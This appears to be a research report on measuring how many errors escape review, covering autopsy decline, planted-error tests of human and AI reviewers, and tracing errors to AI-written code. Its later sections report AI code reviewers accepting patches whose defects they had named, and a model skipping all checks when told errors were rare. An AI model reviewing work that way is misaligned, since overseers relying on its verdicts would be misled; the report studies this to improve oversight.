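Doctors in Zurich autopsied about nine in ten deaths throughout, so selection can't explain much of the fall in errors there. In Boston, the share of deaths autopsied almost halved in the 1970s, which may have hidden an improvement. The samples are small enough that chance alone could produce differences of several percentage points.

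### Missed diagnoses in intensive care

Intensive-care doctors monitor their patients closely and order many tests, but they still miss major diagnoses. A 2012 review of 31 studies, covering 5,863 autopsies, found that 28% of the autopsies revealed at least one missed diagnosis. About 8% revealed a class I error, which is a potentially fatal misdiagnosis. In a model where every patient who died had an autopsy, the rate of class I errors was 6.3%. At that rate, about 34,000 of the 540,000 Americans who die each year during or just after intensive care would have had such an error.

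*Clinical vs. autopsy diagnostic discrepancies in the intensive care unit* (Marcoen, Blot and colleagues, 2024) found similar rates in 42 studies with 6,305 autopsies. An estimated 6.5% of autopsies revealed a class I error and 19.3% a major one. Class I rates had not changed over time.

Marcoen and colleagues also found lower error rates where hospitals performed more autopsies. They conclude that a higher autopsy rate doesn't reveal more major errors, and that hospitals should choose cases on clinical grounds instead of performing autopsies systematically. But their error rate is the number of patients with a missed diagnosis divided by the number of autopsies, so it can fall while the number of errors found rises. If a hospital finds errors in 15 of 50 autopsies and later in 80 of 400, its error rate falls from 30% to 20%, but it has found 65 more errors. Choosing doubtful cases is a sensible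 way to get the most from each autopsy, but it makes the results a poor guide to whether diagnosis is improving.

Studies of single cities and hospitals show different trends in diagnostic error. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* reports that class I errors fell by about 15% between 1988 and 2008, based on 1,800 autopsies in Berlin. *Factors associated with misdiagnosis* found no decline over 14 years, but only 14% of the patients who died had an autopsy. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* reports discrepancies in 23.1% of cases at an intensive care unit that still autopsied 53% of its dead. The unit's earlier studies, published in 2004 and 2007, had found 22.5% and 21%.

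### Why hospitals stopped performing autopsies

Autopsies have become much rarer in many countries. The figures below aren't directly comparable. The US figure covers all deaths, including those that legal officials investigate, while the others cover only hospital autopsies.

| Country | Deaths counted | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All deaths | 19.1% (1972) | 7.4% (2020) |
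| United Kingdom | Hospital inpatients | About 25% (1980s) | 0.69% (2013) |
| Japan | Patients in hospitals that report autopsies | About 50% (1967) | 1.8% (2023) |

The US figures come from *Autopsies in the United States in 2020* (Hoyert, 2023). The older British figure comes from *The death of autopsy?* (Turnbull, Martin and Osborn, 2015), and the newer one from *Hospital autopsy* (Turnbull, Osborn and Nicholas, 2015). The Japanese figures come from *Trends in Pathological Autopsy in Japan From 1958 to 2023* (Uozaki, Kikuchi and Watanabe, 2025).

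The decline in the US total understates the loss of checks on diagnosis because the share of autopsies done for homicides, accidents and other external causes rose from 19% in 1972 to 60% in 2020. Hoyert's figures imply that pathologists autopsied 16% or 17% of people who died of disease in 1972. In 2020, they autopsied 3.0%. National autopsy data are missing from 1995 to 2002 because budget cuts stopped their collection.

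In 1971, the organisation that accredits US hospitals stopped requiring them to autopsy 20% to 25% of patients who died, and in 1986 the federal health programmes stopped paying for autopsies, according to *The evolution of postmortem investigation* (Solomon, Gascho and colleagues, 2025). An official of the accrediting organisation told KUNM (2012) that more autopsies would make death certificates more accurate, but that the organisation was taking no action to increase them. Hospitals also had little proof of a benefit to justify the cost. As of the 2002 AHRQ report, no study had tested whether autopsy findings improve later care.

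Doctors' growing confidence in CT and MRI scans also made autopsies seem less necessary, as NPR (2011) reported. Some doctors worry about lawsuits, although Shojania and Burton found no reported malpractice case that arose solely from an unexpected autopsy finding. Families have to consent to a hospital autopsy. According to a study cited by Solomon and colleagues, families most often refuse because they think they already know the cause of death.

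Refusal of consent isn't always the main obstacle to autopsy. *Closing the gap* (Partida Contreras, Darcy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Texas teaching hospital where autopsies fell from 3.9% of adult inpatient deaths in 2019 to 0.57% in 2025. The hospital obtained 48 signed consents in 2025 but performed only 4 autopsies. Many consent forms had missing signatures or other mistakes. Of the 40 trainee doctors surveyed, 95% had never attended an autopsy.

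The decline may also sustain itself. Doctors who never see autopsy results don't learn which diagnoses they missed, which makes autopsies seem even less necessary.

### How fewer autopsies hide errors

Suppose 1,000 patients die in a hospital each year, and doctors missed a major diagnosis in 100 of them. The hospital then cuts autopsies from 40% of deaths to 5%. The table compares choosing deaths for autopsy at random with choosing doubtful cases. The figures for doubtful cases use the 2002 model's estimates for 2000, scaled up so that autopsies on all 1,000 patients would find all 100 errors.

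| Autopsies | Errors found, random choice | Share of autopsies | Errors found, doubtful cases | Share of autopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 10% | 79 | 20% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 14 | 28% |

The number of errors found falls by more than four fifths whether the hospital chooses cases at random or selects doubtful ones. With random choice, it examines an eighth as many cases and finds an eighth as many errors. Selecting doubtful cases helps, but it can't make up for the lost autopsies. Even if every autopsy revealed a missed diagnosis, 50 autopsies would identify only 50 of the 100 patients.

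If a hospital does fewer autopsies while its diagnosis stays the same, a manager who watches the number of recorded errors would conclude that diagnosis had improved. If doctors choose the doubtful cases for autopsy, the share of autopsies with errors may rise, and a manager who watches that share might conclude that diagnosis had got worse.

When an organisation cuts back any independent check, recorded errors fall unless true errors rise enough to compensate. If cases were chosen for autopsy at random, missed diagnoses would have to increase eightfold, from 100 to 800, before 50 autopsies again revealed 40. Nobody can tell whether a fall in outside discoveries is harmless or worrying without a record of how much checking took place.

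In real hospitals, the choice of which deaths to autopsy falls somewhere between random and perfect. At Leiden University Hospital in 1984, doctors rated how certain they were of their diagnoses before the autopsy, which then found major errors in 4% of the "certain" cases, 15% of the "probable" ones and 46% of the "uncertain" ones. But at two Massachusetts hospitals in 1984 and 1985, doctors' predictions of surprises had no significant relationship to the major errors found. In *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, Shojania, Burton and colleagues compare three intensive-care studies. Autopsies revealed important missed diagnoses in 39% of cases where 8% of the dead were autopsied, 32% where 53% were, and 26% where 93% were. These rates differ less than one would expect if doctors were good at choosing which deaths to autopsy.

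The same paper shows how to correct for missing autopsies, using a study of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. Doctors had diagnosed 77 cases before death and autopsies revealed another 6, so doctors seemed to catch 77 out of 83, or 93%. But the hospital autopsied only 14% of its dead. The correction has three steps:

1. If the hospital had chosen autopsies at random, the total number of missed cases would be 6 / 0.14, or about 43.
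2. Doctors tend to choose doubtful cases, so 43 is too high. The model predicts major errors in 26% of autopsies at this hospital's autopsy rate and in 10% if it autopsied everyone. Multiplying 43 by 10/26 gives about 16 missed cases.
3. Doctors therefore caught about 77 out of 93 cases, or just over 82%.

The correction becomes unreliable when autopsies are few. For tuberculosis in San Francisco, it lowered the apparent catch rate from 96% to 83%, but the plausible range was 42% to 91%, depending on the assumed autopsy rate. Shojania and colleagues conclude that autopsy rates below 10% are too low to assess diagnosis reliably.

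### Whether scans can replace autopsies

The best argument for performing fewer autopsies is that scans now find diseases while patients are still alive, and some evidence supports it. Major errors in Zurich halved between 1972 and 1992, when CT was spreading through hospitals. Fröhlich, Ryan and Murphy (2014), in *Are autopsy findings still relevant to the management of critically ill patients*, found discrepancies in 21% of intensive-care cases at one university hospital, but only 2.4% had one that might have affected the outcome.

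Scans can't fully explain the decline, however. The autopsy rate in Japanese hospitals began to fall in the late 1960s, before CT existed, and the US accrediting body dropped its minimum in 1971. The availability of accurate scans also doesn't guarantee an accurate diagnosis, because a doctor who suspects a different disease may not order one. The corrected catch rate for aortic dissection was well below the accuracy reported for the usual tests.

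According to Solomon and colleagues, CT scans of the dead are better than autopsies at showing broken bones, foreign objects and trapped air, but worse at showing damage to organs and soft tissue and at identifying various diseases of the blood vessels. That is a serious weakness in intensive care, where vascular events such as clots and bleeding made up 41% of the class I errors in the 2012 review. CT is also a less independent check than an autopsy, because a scan after death may miss the same things as a scan done while the patient was alive. However, CT costs less, some families who object to dissection may accept it, and other experts can review the images later.

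Even if better scans justify fewer autopsies, as they may, hospitals still need to check how accurate their diagnoses are. Autopsies on a random sample of deaths would avoid the bias of choosing doubtful cases, but the sample would have to be fairly large. If a hospital found 5 major errors in 50 randomly chosen autopsies, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. If ten similar hospitals pooled their results and found 50 errors in 500 autopsies, they could narrow this range to about 7% to 13%. Some families would refuse, so the hospitals would need to record which deaths they had selected but could not examine.

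## Experiments that plant errors to measure reviewers' misses

Much work has no stronger check comparable to the autopsy, or has one that costs too much to use often. An organisation can instead insert its own errors into the work and count how many its reviewers find. Because it knows how many it inserted, it can calculate the reviewers' miss rate on those errors as soon as the review ends.

### Estimating natural errors from planted ones

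Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, suggested planting errors in a program to estimate how many other errors it contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits him with the idea and works out the statistics. Someone plants *S* errors. A tester who doesn't know where they are finds *s* of them, along with *n* natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the tester has probably found about the same share of each, so

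estimated natural errors *N* = *n* × *S* / *s*

In the report's example, someone plants 20 errors and the tester finds 25, of which 6 are planted and 19 natural. The estimated number of natural errors is 19 × 20 / 6, or about 63, which leaves 44 to find. The tester missed 14 of the 20 planted errors, a miss rate of 70%. The method is closely related to capture-recapture, with the planted errors in place of the first reviewer's list.

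Small numbers make the estimate unstable. If 5 of the 25 errors had been planted, the estimate would be 80, and with 4 it would be 105. In another of the report's examples, the tester finds 25 errors, including 4 of the 25 marked ones. If the marked errors are planted, the estimate is 131 natural errors, with a 90% confidence interval of 63 to 303.

### When planted errors are easier to find

The estimate depends on the planted errors being like the natural ones, as Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, tells students in a set of lecture notes. People who invent errors may find it easier to invent obvious ones. Suppose a program has 100 natural errors and someone plants 20 easy ones:

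| | Present | Share found | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Planted errors | 20 | 80% | 16 |

If a tester finds 40 of 100 natural errors and 16 of 20 planted ones, the estimate is 40 × 20 / 16 = 50 natural errors, so only 10 seem to be left when 60 really are. If the planted errors were harder to find than the natural ones and the tester found only 4 of them, the estimate would be 200.

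The Air Force report discusses sorting errors by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. This works only for groups in which the tester finds errors. In the report's example, the tester finds no hard errors, so the hard group has no estimate.

A biased test can still show a trend. If reviewers' miss rate on the same kind of planted error rises from 20% to 40%, they have probably become worse at finding natural errors too, even if neither figure matches their miss rate on natural errors. But the test can't detect a change in the natural errors. Suppose AI starts to make subtler mistakes, and the tester now finds only 20 of the 100 natural errors but still finds 16 of the 20 planted ones. The miss rate on planted errors stays at 20% while the true escape rate rises from 60% to 80%. Mills's formula gives 20 × 20 / 16 = 25 natural errors, half the earlier estimate, so the work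 appears to have improved.

### Errors planted in medical manuscripts

In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and sent it to several hundred reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. No reviewer spotted more than five, and many found none, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested 607 BMJ reviewers in a randomised trial. One group had face-to-face training, another had a self-taught package, and a control group had no training. Over the course of the study, the researchers sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The economist Chris Blattman quotes the average results:

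| Paper | Major errors found, out of 9 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 2.58 | 71% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 70% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 67% |

Without a control group, nobody could tell whether reviewers had improved slightly or the third paper's errors were easier to find. Both trained groups found more major errors than the control group after the training, but the difference had disappeared six months later, according to a summary on a website of the non-profit ASAPbio. An organisation that tested its reviewers only immediately after training would overestimate the lasting benefit.

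Journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each caught 29% of the errors independently, together they would catch 64%. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to find the same errors.

Scoring reviewers by the number of planted errors they report can also exaggerate what they missed. Times Higher Education published a letter from someone who had reviewed a BMJ paper with eight planted errors. The reviewer had told the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list. This reviewer would score at most three out of eight, although the review would have kept the paper out of the journal.

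That can't explain every failure. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports an experiment with a fictitious manuscript in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to record both which errors a reviewer named and whether the reviewer would have stopped the work.

### Airport screening and the effect of rarity

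Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. The operators of SAGE, a US air-defence system from the Cold War, used a similar technique to keep people attentive during hours of watching radar screens. Airports do the same with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The threat exists only in the image, so nobody has to remove anything from the bag afterwards. The machine displays a message saying that the threat was fictitious if the screener flags it, and reports a miss if the screener doesn't. This gives managers a continuous record of each screener's miss rate.

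Airports need such tests partly because real threats are so rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed far more of the tools when few images contained one:

| Share of images with a target | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

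If reviewers of AI-written work behave similarly, their miss rate will rise as the AI improves, even if their incentives to check don't weaken as described earlier. The total number of missed errors may still fall. At the rates in the table, reviewers of 1,000 items miss 16 errors if 10% of the items have one, but only 3 if 1% do.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more attentive. If 1% of items contain a natural error and planted errors raise the share to 10%, the measured miss rate might be 16%, when it would be 30% without the programme. The 16% accurately describes reviewers working under the programme, but not a team that stops planting errors or never started. Changing the planting rate over time could also produce a trend in the measured miss rate by itself.

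The exact percentages may not carry over to code or reports. The volunteers made quick decisions about pictures, while a reviewer may spend an hour on one document.

### An AI system that stopped 64 of 65 planted defects

In 2026, several researchers planted errors in AI-written work to test AI reviewers. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, tested a system whose AI agents analyse X-ray telescope data and write the software tools they need. Each new tool must pass an automatic gate, which runs tests and checks for signs of invented data. An AI model from a different provider then reviews the code. A person makes the final decision to trust the tool, but the experiment covered only the gate and the AI reviewer.

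Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the software and also submitted 69 changes without a planted defect:

| Outcome | With a planted defect | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The gate rejected it | 18 | 0 |
| The AI reviewer rejected it | 46 | 40 |
| The system accepted it | 1 | 29 |

When Zhou removed the AI reviewer, 46 of the 65 defects got through. When he instead switched off either the tool's own tests or the scan for invented data, none got through, because the reviewer caught everything the missing check would have stopped. The final catch rate therefore did not show that a check was missing. In those runs the reviewer also caught the one defect it had accepted before, so its verdict on identical code could change.

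The reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 changes without a planted defect (58%), which is a serious drawback. If one submission in ten had a serious defect, only about one in six of this reviewer's rejections would be of defective submissions. Zhou found that most of the objections to changes without a planted defect identified real weaknesses in the tests or code, so the false-alarm figure is probably too high. Still, a miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects everything misses nothing. The eight models that Zhou tried as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that passed the gate, and made between 0 and 40 false rejections. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most good changes.

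The planted defects may also have favoured the reviewer. Eleven of them came from objections that the system's own code reviewer had raised during earlier work, so this kind of reviewer was known to notice them. Even for defects like these, one miss in 65 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%.

### How a stated error rate changes checking

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer checks less when it expects fewer errors. The reviewer, a Claude model, received one-page briefs with nine financial figures each, and some briefs contained one planted error. It could look up the true figures one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 600. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% (27/600) of briefs had an error.

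In one experiment with 120 reviews, Lijo told the model the true error rate. In 96% of the reviews, the model looked up either none or all of the nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up none in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it looked up all nine in about half of them, and at 10% or higher it looked up all nine every time.

In another experiment, 12 of 40 briefs had a planted error. When Lijo gave the model the true rate of 30%, it missed none. When he told it 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed 9 of the 12 errors. When he added an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified, the model still missed 7 of the 12. In 26 of those 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified but checked nothing.

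The model corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, so every miss came from a line it didn't look up. The same reviewer's miss rate was 0% or 75% depending on one number in its instructions. A planted-error test is therefore informative only if the reviewer expects about as many errors as in ordinary work. Lijo tested a single model with explicit costs, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

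Lijo also planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but could not because the AI that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts.

### Faults that reviewers noticed but accepted

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used naturally occurring errors instead of planted ones. They collected 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a coding benchmark's standard tests, but stricter tests or a later check found 55 of them to be wrong. Three Claude models each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, producing 495 reviews of wrong patches.

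The models accepted the wrong patch in 290 of these reviews, or 59%. The rate ranged from 45% to 78% depending on the model and setting. In 111 of the 290, the review named the defect but accepted the patch anyway. If a miss means that the reviewer neither rejected the patch nor named the defect, the miss rate falls from 59% to 36%.

Some of these acceptances may have been correct. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, an AI model judged that the original request did not require the behaviour the stricter test checked. It judged the requirement clear for only six patches. At medium and high effort, two of the three reviewing models accepted just one of those six. Planted errors have an advantage here because someone decides beforehand what counts as an error.

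Shen and colleagues' reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of wrong patches, while Zhou's system accepted fewer than 2% of planted defects. Planted defects may be easier to spot, but Zhou's reviewer was also much stricter. It rejected 58% of changes without a planted defect, compared with 6% to 20% of correct patches for the Claude models. The two studies also covered different kinds of software. An organisation therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured with planted errors applies to the errors AI systems actually make.

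### How many planted errors are enough

A test with too few planted errors can produce a convincing but unreliable result, as Kwon (2026) found in *We Fixed the Scorer First*. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and ran several AI review procedures three times on each file, for 24 results per procedure. A two-pass procedure found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, and a single-pass procedure found it in 14. A standard statistical test gave *p* = 0.017, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time.

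That test treats the 24 runs as independent, but a procedure usually found a defect in all three runs or in none, so the repeats added little information. Kwon compared the procedures file by file and found that the two-pass version did better on five files and the same on three. If the procedures were equally good, each of the five differences would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all five would favour the same procedure is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% limit. In a comparison with an outside tool, the same kind of correction raised *p* from 0.019 to 0.109.

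Kwon does not conclude that the procedures were equally good, because a test on eight files could detect only a very large difference. A follow-up would need 12 to 25 files to detect the effects Kwon considered most relevant, and more runs on the same eight wouldn't help.

Following a miss rate over time usually takes many more planted errors. To tell a rate of *p*₁ in one period from *p*₂ in another, an organisation needs roughly this many different planted errors in each period:

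(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, so the organisation needs about 200 planted errors in each period.

| Change in miss rate | Planted errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | About 680 |
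| 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| 10% to 30% | About 60 |
| 10% to 40% | About 30 |

With only 20 planted errors per period, reviewers would miss two on average at a 10% miss rate and four at a 20% rate. But a team whose rate was still 10% would miss four or more in about 13% of periods, so a small organisation may have to compare whole years instead of months. If it has enough old data to know that its earlier rate was 10%, it can detect a rise to 20% with about 85 new planted errors.

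Showing each error to several reviewers provides less information than the same number of independent results. If three people review each error and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the three results provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Getting the equivalent of 200 independent results would take about 130 different errors and 400 reviews.

### Keeping the results comparable over time

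The best models for realistic planted errors are probably errors that the organisation's own reviewers missed and someone found after release. These errors are known to have escaped review, unlike the objections that Zhou reused. They still exclude errors that nobody has found, so a good score on them doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch the most subtle errors.

The organisation has to keep replacing its planted errors, because people remember the old ones and AI models may have seen public ones in training. Shen and colleagues asked their strongest model, Opus, to reproduce the official Django fixes from only a description of the problem. It recovered 67% of the changed lines that the description did not contain. This knowledge didn't seem to help it review. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it could reproduce completely, and 31% for problems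 whose fix it could reproduce only in part. It may have compared the patches with the fix it remembered, though the problems it could reproduce completely may also have been harder. Lijo avoided material the models had seen in training by taking his figures from company filings that appeared after the training data were collected.

New errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones they replace. When Lijo limited the number of lookups, his reviewer caught 89% of wrong figures that came from another company, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds. Suppose reviewers miss 11% of one kind of error and 50% of another. If the share of the easier kind in the test rises from half to 80%, the overall miss rate falls from about 31% to 19%, even though the reviewers have not improved. Keeping the mix constant prevents this. Leaving some old errors in each new set also helps. If reviewers do as well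 as before on the old errors but worse on the new ones, the new errors may be harder, or the reviewers may remember the old ones.

Reviewers must not be able to recognise a planted error by anything except the fault itself. Kwon used fabricated claims labelled "SEED" to test the AI model that scored the reviews, and changing the labels made no difference. But in another of Kwon's tests, the labels and the order of the items revealed the answers, so Kwon replaced the set. In ordinary work, an unusual author name or a change made at an odd time of day could also reveal a planted error. Someone outside the review team should choose and insert the errors, at a steady rate that reviewers don't know. Some items without planted errors should get the same scrutiny, so that the organisation can also track false alarms.

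Planted errors also have to be removed. If reviewers miss 20% of 200 planted errors, 40 known faults pass review. Zhou avoided this danger by using copies of the software. In a live system, the organisation needs to keep a complete list of the planted errors, hidden from reviewers, and block release until all of them are removed. The safest time to remove a planted error is straight after the reviewer's decision, before anyone builds on the faulty work, but the test then measures only that one check. To learn whether a later check would catch the error, or how long it would survive, the organisation has to leave it in a separate copy of the system that no customer uses.

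## Tracing an error to AI or human work

Planted errors test reviewers, but to find out whether checking is falling behind AI-produced work in particular, an organisation also has to know which of its natural errors came from AI. Suppose errors went undetected for 20 days on average before a company adopted AI, and for 30 days a year later. If half of the errors now come from AI, those might last 40 days while errors by people still last 20, in which case reviewers need better ways to check AI-written work. Alternatively, both kinds might last 30 days on average because reviewers have too much to read, in which case they need more time. The overall average is the same in both cases, so the company has to attribute each error to AI or to people. Most of the methods for doing this come from software, where version control already records every change.

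### Labels on commits

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change code with little supervision, often mark their own work. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), an agent may be listed as a commit's author or as a co-author under its user's name, or it may add a line such as "Generated by: Claude" to the commit message. Some projects also ask people to disclose AI help. One has contributors label each change as fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written (*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, 2026).

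These labels miss a lot of AI work. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories. In a snapshot from October 2025, they found 850,157 commits with signs of Anthropic's agent Claude Code. A search for the agent's own account would have found only 3.3% of these. The number of Claude Code commits that carried no sign of the agent is unknown.

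Whether AI work is labeled depends partly on the tool. OpenAI's Codex CLI leaves no trackable mark by default, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). A "squash merge", which combines several commits into one, can also erase labels. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits by Codex, while another team had counted 814,522 Codex pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review). Claude Code had the opposite pattern, with only 5,137 pull requests.

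Commits and pull requests also contain different kinds of work. For Devin, an agent that appears in both, new features made up 45% of the pull requests whose titles stated a type, but 21% of such commits. Bug fixes made up 27% of those pull requests and 46% of those commits. An analyst who collects labels from only one of these places therefore gets an unrepresentative sample of AI work.

Disclosure by people is uneven too. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) found that the median quantum-computing project disclosed AI use on 0.43% of its 2026 pull requests, compared with 4.56% for the median mainstream scientific project. All eight mainstream projects ask for disclosure, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do, so the gap may reflect the rules more than the use of AI. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI, so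 an error rate for AI work there would mostly describe one person's habits. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no co-author labels from AI agents in 23,065 commits by students, although some students credited AI tools in their project descriptions.

### Line-by-line records, classifiers and session logs

A label on a commit doesn't show which of its lines AI wrote. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), the labelling standard that Chan and colleagues mention, is still a draft. It would record both AI and human contributions, along with the model and conversation that produced each AI contribution. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (April 2026), a short review by a technology consultancy, reported early interest from teams and rated the standard as something to assess.

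Any such record needs a rule for lines that a person edits after AI has written them. *Tracybot* (2026) describes a tool that links AI-written lines to the prompts behind them. When someone edits a block of code, the tool compares the old and new versions, and if their similarity is above 0.75, it still attributes the block to AI. This keeps a formatting change from relabeling AI code as human code. But changing ">" to ">=" in a long block would also leave the similarity above 0.75, so if a person introduced an error that way, the tool could attribute it to AI.

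When labels are missing, a classifier can guess whether a person or an AI wrote the code. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 40,000 files that people wrote between 2008 and 2010, before AI could write code, and about as many from 11 language models. Seven detectors designed for ordinary text either missed much of the AI code or flagged too much human code, so the researchers combined several of them.

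Using old code makes the human labels reliable, but it also makes the test easier, because a classifier could succeed by recognising old code rather than human code. The subjects also differed, with web and application code making up 56% of the AI files and 26% of the human ones. In practice, a classifier has to separate AI code from human code written in the same month for the same project. The code itself may also contain few clues. *AgenTag* (2026), which tries to identify the agent behind a pull request, found that the code changes added almost nothing to its accuracy.

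Session logs contain more information than labels because they record what the person asked for and what the agent did. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a format that combines such logs with a record of who produced each piece of code. The logs have to be complete, because *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) found that AI-written summaries of them shortened or obscured what the agent had decided.

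### From a repair back to the original mistake

Even with perfect labels, someone has to work out which change introduced an error. The usual method is SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It relies on the same "blame" lookup that researchers use to date security flaws.

Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders of 50 or more. An AI agent wrote the function below on 3 March, and a person changed the rate on 10 April.

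| Line | Code before the repair | Last changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def shipping(total, weight):` | 3 March, by AI |
| 2 | `rate = 2` | 10 April, by a person |
| 3 | `if total > 50:` | 3 March, by AI |
| 4 | `return 0` | 3 March, by AI |
| 5 | `return rate * weight` | 3 March, by AI |

On 2 June, a customer complains about paying for shipping on an order of exactly 50. A programmer repairs the function on 5 June by changing ">" to ">=" in line 3. SZZ then works as follows:

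1. Find the repair, usually by matching the commit of 5 June to the bug report.
2. List the existing lines that the repair changed or deleted. Here that is only line 3.
3. Look up the last change to each of those lines before the repair. For line 3, it was the AI's commit of 3 March.
4. Discard any commit made after the bug report. The commit of 3 March stays.

SZZ correctly attributes the error to the AI, with a latency of 91 days. Small changes to the example make it fail:

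- *A later edit.* If the person had also renamed "total" on 10 April, SZZ would attribute the error to that person and give a latency of 53 days.
- *A missing line.* If the error were a missing check for negative weights, the repair would only add a line, and SZZ would have nothing to trace.
- *A cause elsewhere.* If someone had switched all prices from dollars to cents in another file, the repair would change 50 to 5000 in line 3. SZZ would attribute the error to the AI, whose code was correct when it wrote it.

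All of these happen in practice. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) used 76,046 pairs of repairs and original mistakes that Linux kernel developers had recorded. SZZ could not trace about 17% of the repairs, and more than 13% of the commits that introduced errors shared no file with the repair. In a smaller Linux test in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026), 49% of the commits that the original SZZ named were responsible (its precision), and it found 60% of the responsible commits (its recall).

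AI agents are much better at this. Risse and Böhme measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1. The original SZZ scored 0.54 and their agent scored 0.81. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a repository without prescribing how to search it. It scored 0.77 on 79 repairs of Java code, and 0.94 after the researchers corrected wrong or ambiguous answers in the test set. They found those answers by examining the agent's failures, so the higher score may be somewhat too high.

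The test repairs may also be easier to trace than average. They came from *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021), which collected repairs whose messages named the responsible commit. Developers probably name that commit more often when it is easy to find.

To compare AI with people, SZZ only has to find a commit by the right kind of author, even if it's the wrong commit. Khosravani and Mockus used a rougher method that takes the previous commit to the same file. On 357 cases, this method and ordinary SZZ gave the same answer about whether the author was AI or human 99% of the time. But ordinary SZZ attributed only about 4 of these cases to AI and the rougher method about 7, so the two would have agreed on nearly all cases even if they disagreed about most of the AI ones.

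### How missing labels distort the comparison

Suppose a company has 100,000 lines of code, half of them written by AI. Reviewers have let 1,000 errors through, 400 of them in AI-written lines. Only a random 70% of the AI-written lines are labeled as AI work, and the company counts all other lines as human work.

| | Lines | Escaped errors | Errors per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 50,000 | 400 | 8.0 |
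| Written by people | 50,000 | 600 | 12.0 |
| Labelled as AI | 35,000 | 280 | 8.0 |
| Without a label | 65,000 | 720 | 11.1 |

The AI's apparent share of the errors falls from 40% to 28%, but the ratio of the two error rates rises only from 0.67 (8/12) to 0.72 (8/11.1). The labelled lines are a fair sample of the AI's work, so their error rate is correct. Only the comparison group's rate is wrong, because that group includes 15,000 lines of AI code.

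Latency is also fairly robust to missing labels. If AI errors last 60 days on average and human errors 30, and the unlabelled errors, which include some by AI, last 35, the apparent gap is 25 days instead of 30. The AI's share of errors, by contrast, can show a false trend. If the company goes from labelling 40% of AI work to labelling 90%, the apparent share rises from 16% to 36% even though the AI's errors haven't changed.

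A classifier causes a similar distortion. If it correctly labels 90% of AI code and 90% of human code, it attributes 420 of the errors to AI, and the ratio is again 0.72.

These results depend on labels being missing at random. Developers may be less likely to label AI code when they are in a hurry or when a project discourages AI, and that code may also be riskier. If the labelled 70% of AI lines contained only 40% of the AI's errors, the apparent ratio of AI to human errors per line would fall to 0.35. If developers instead labelled their riskiest AI work most carefully, and the labelled lines contained 90% of the AI's errors, the ratio would rise to 1.04.

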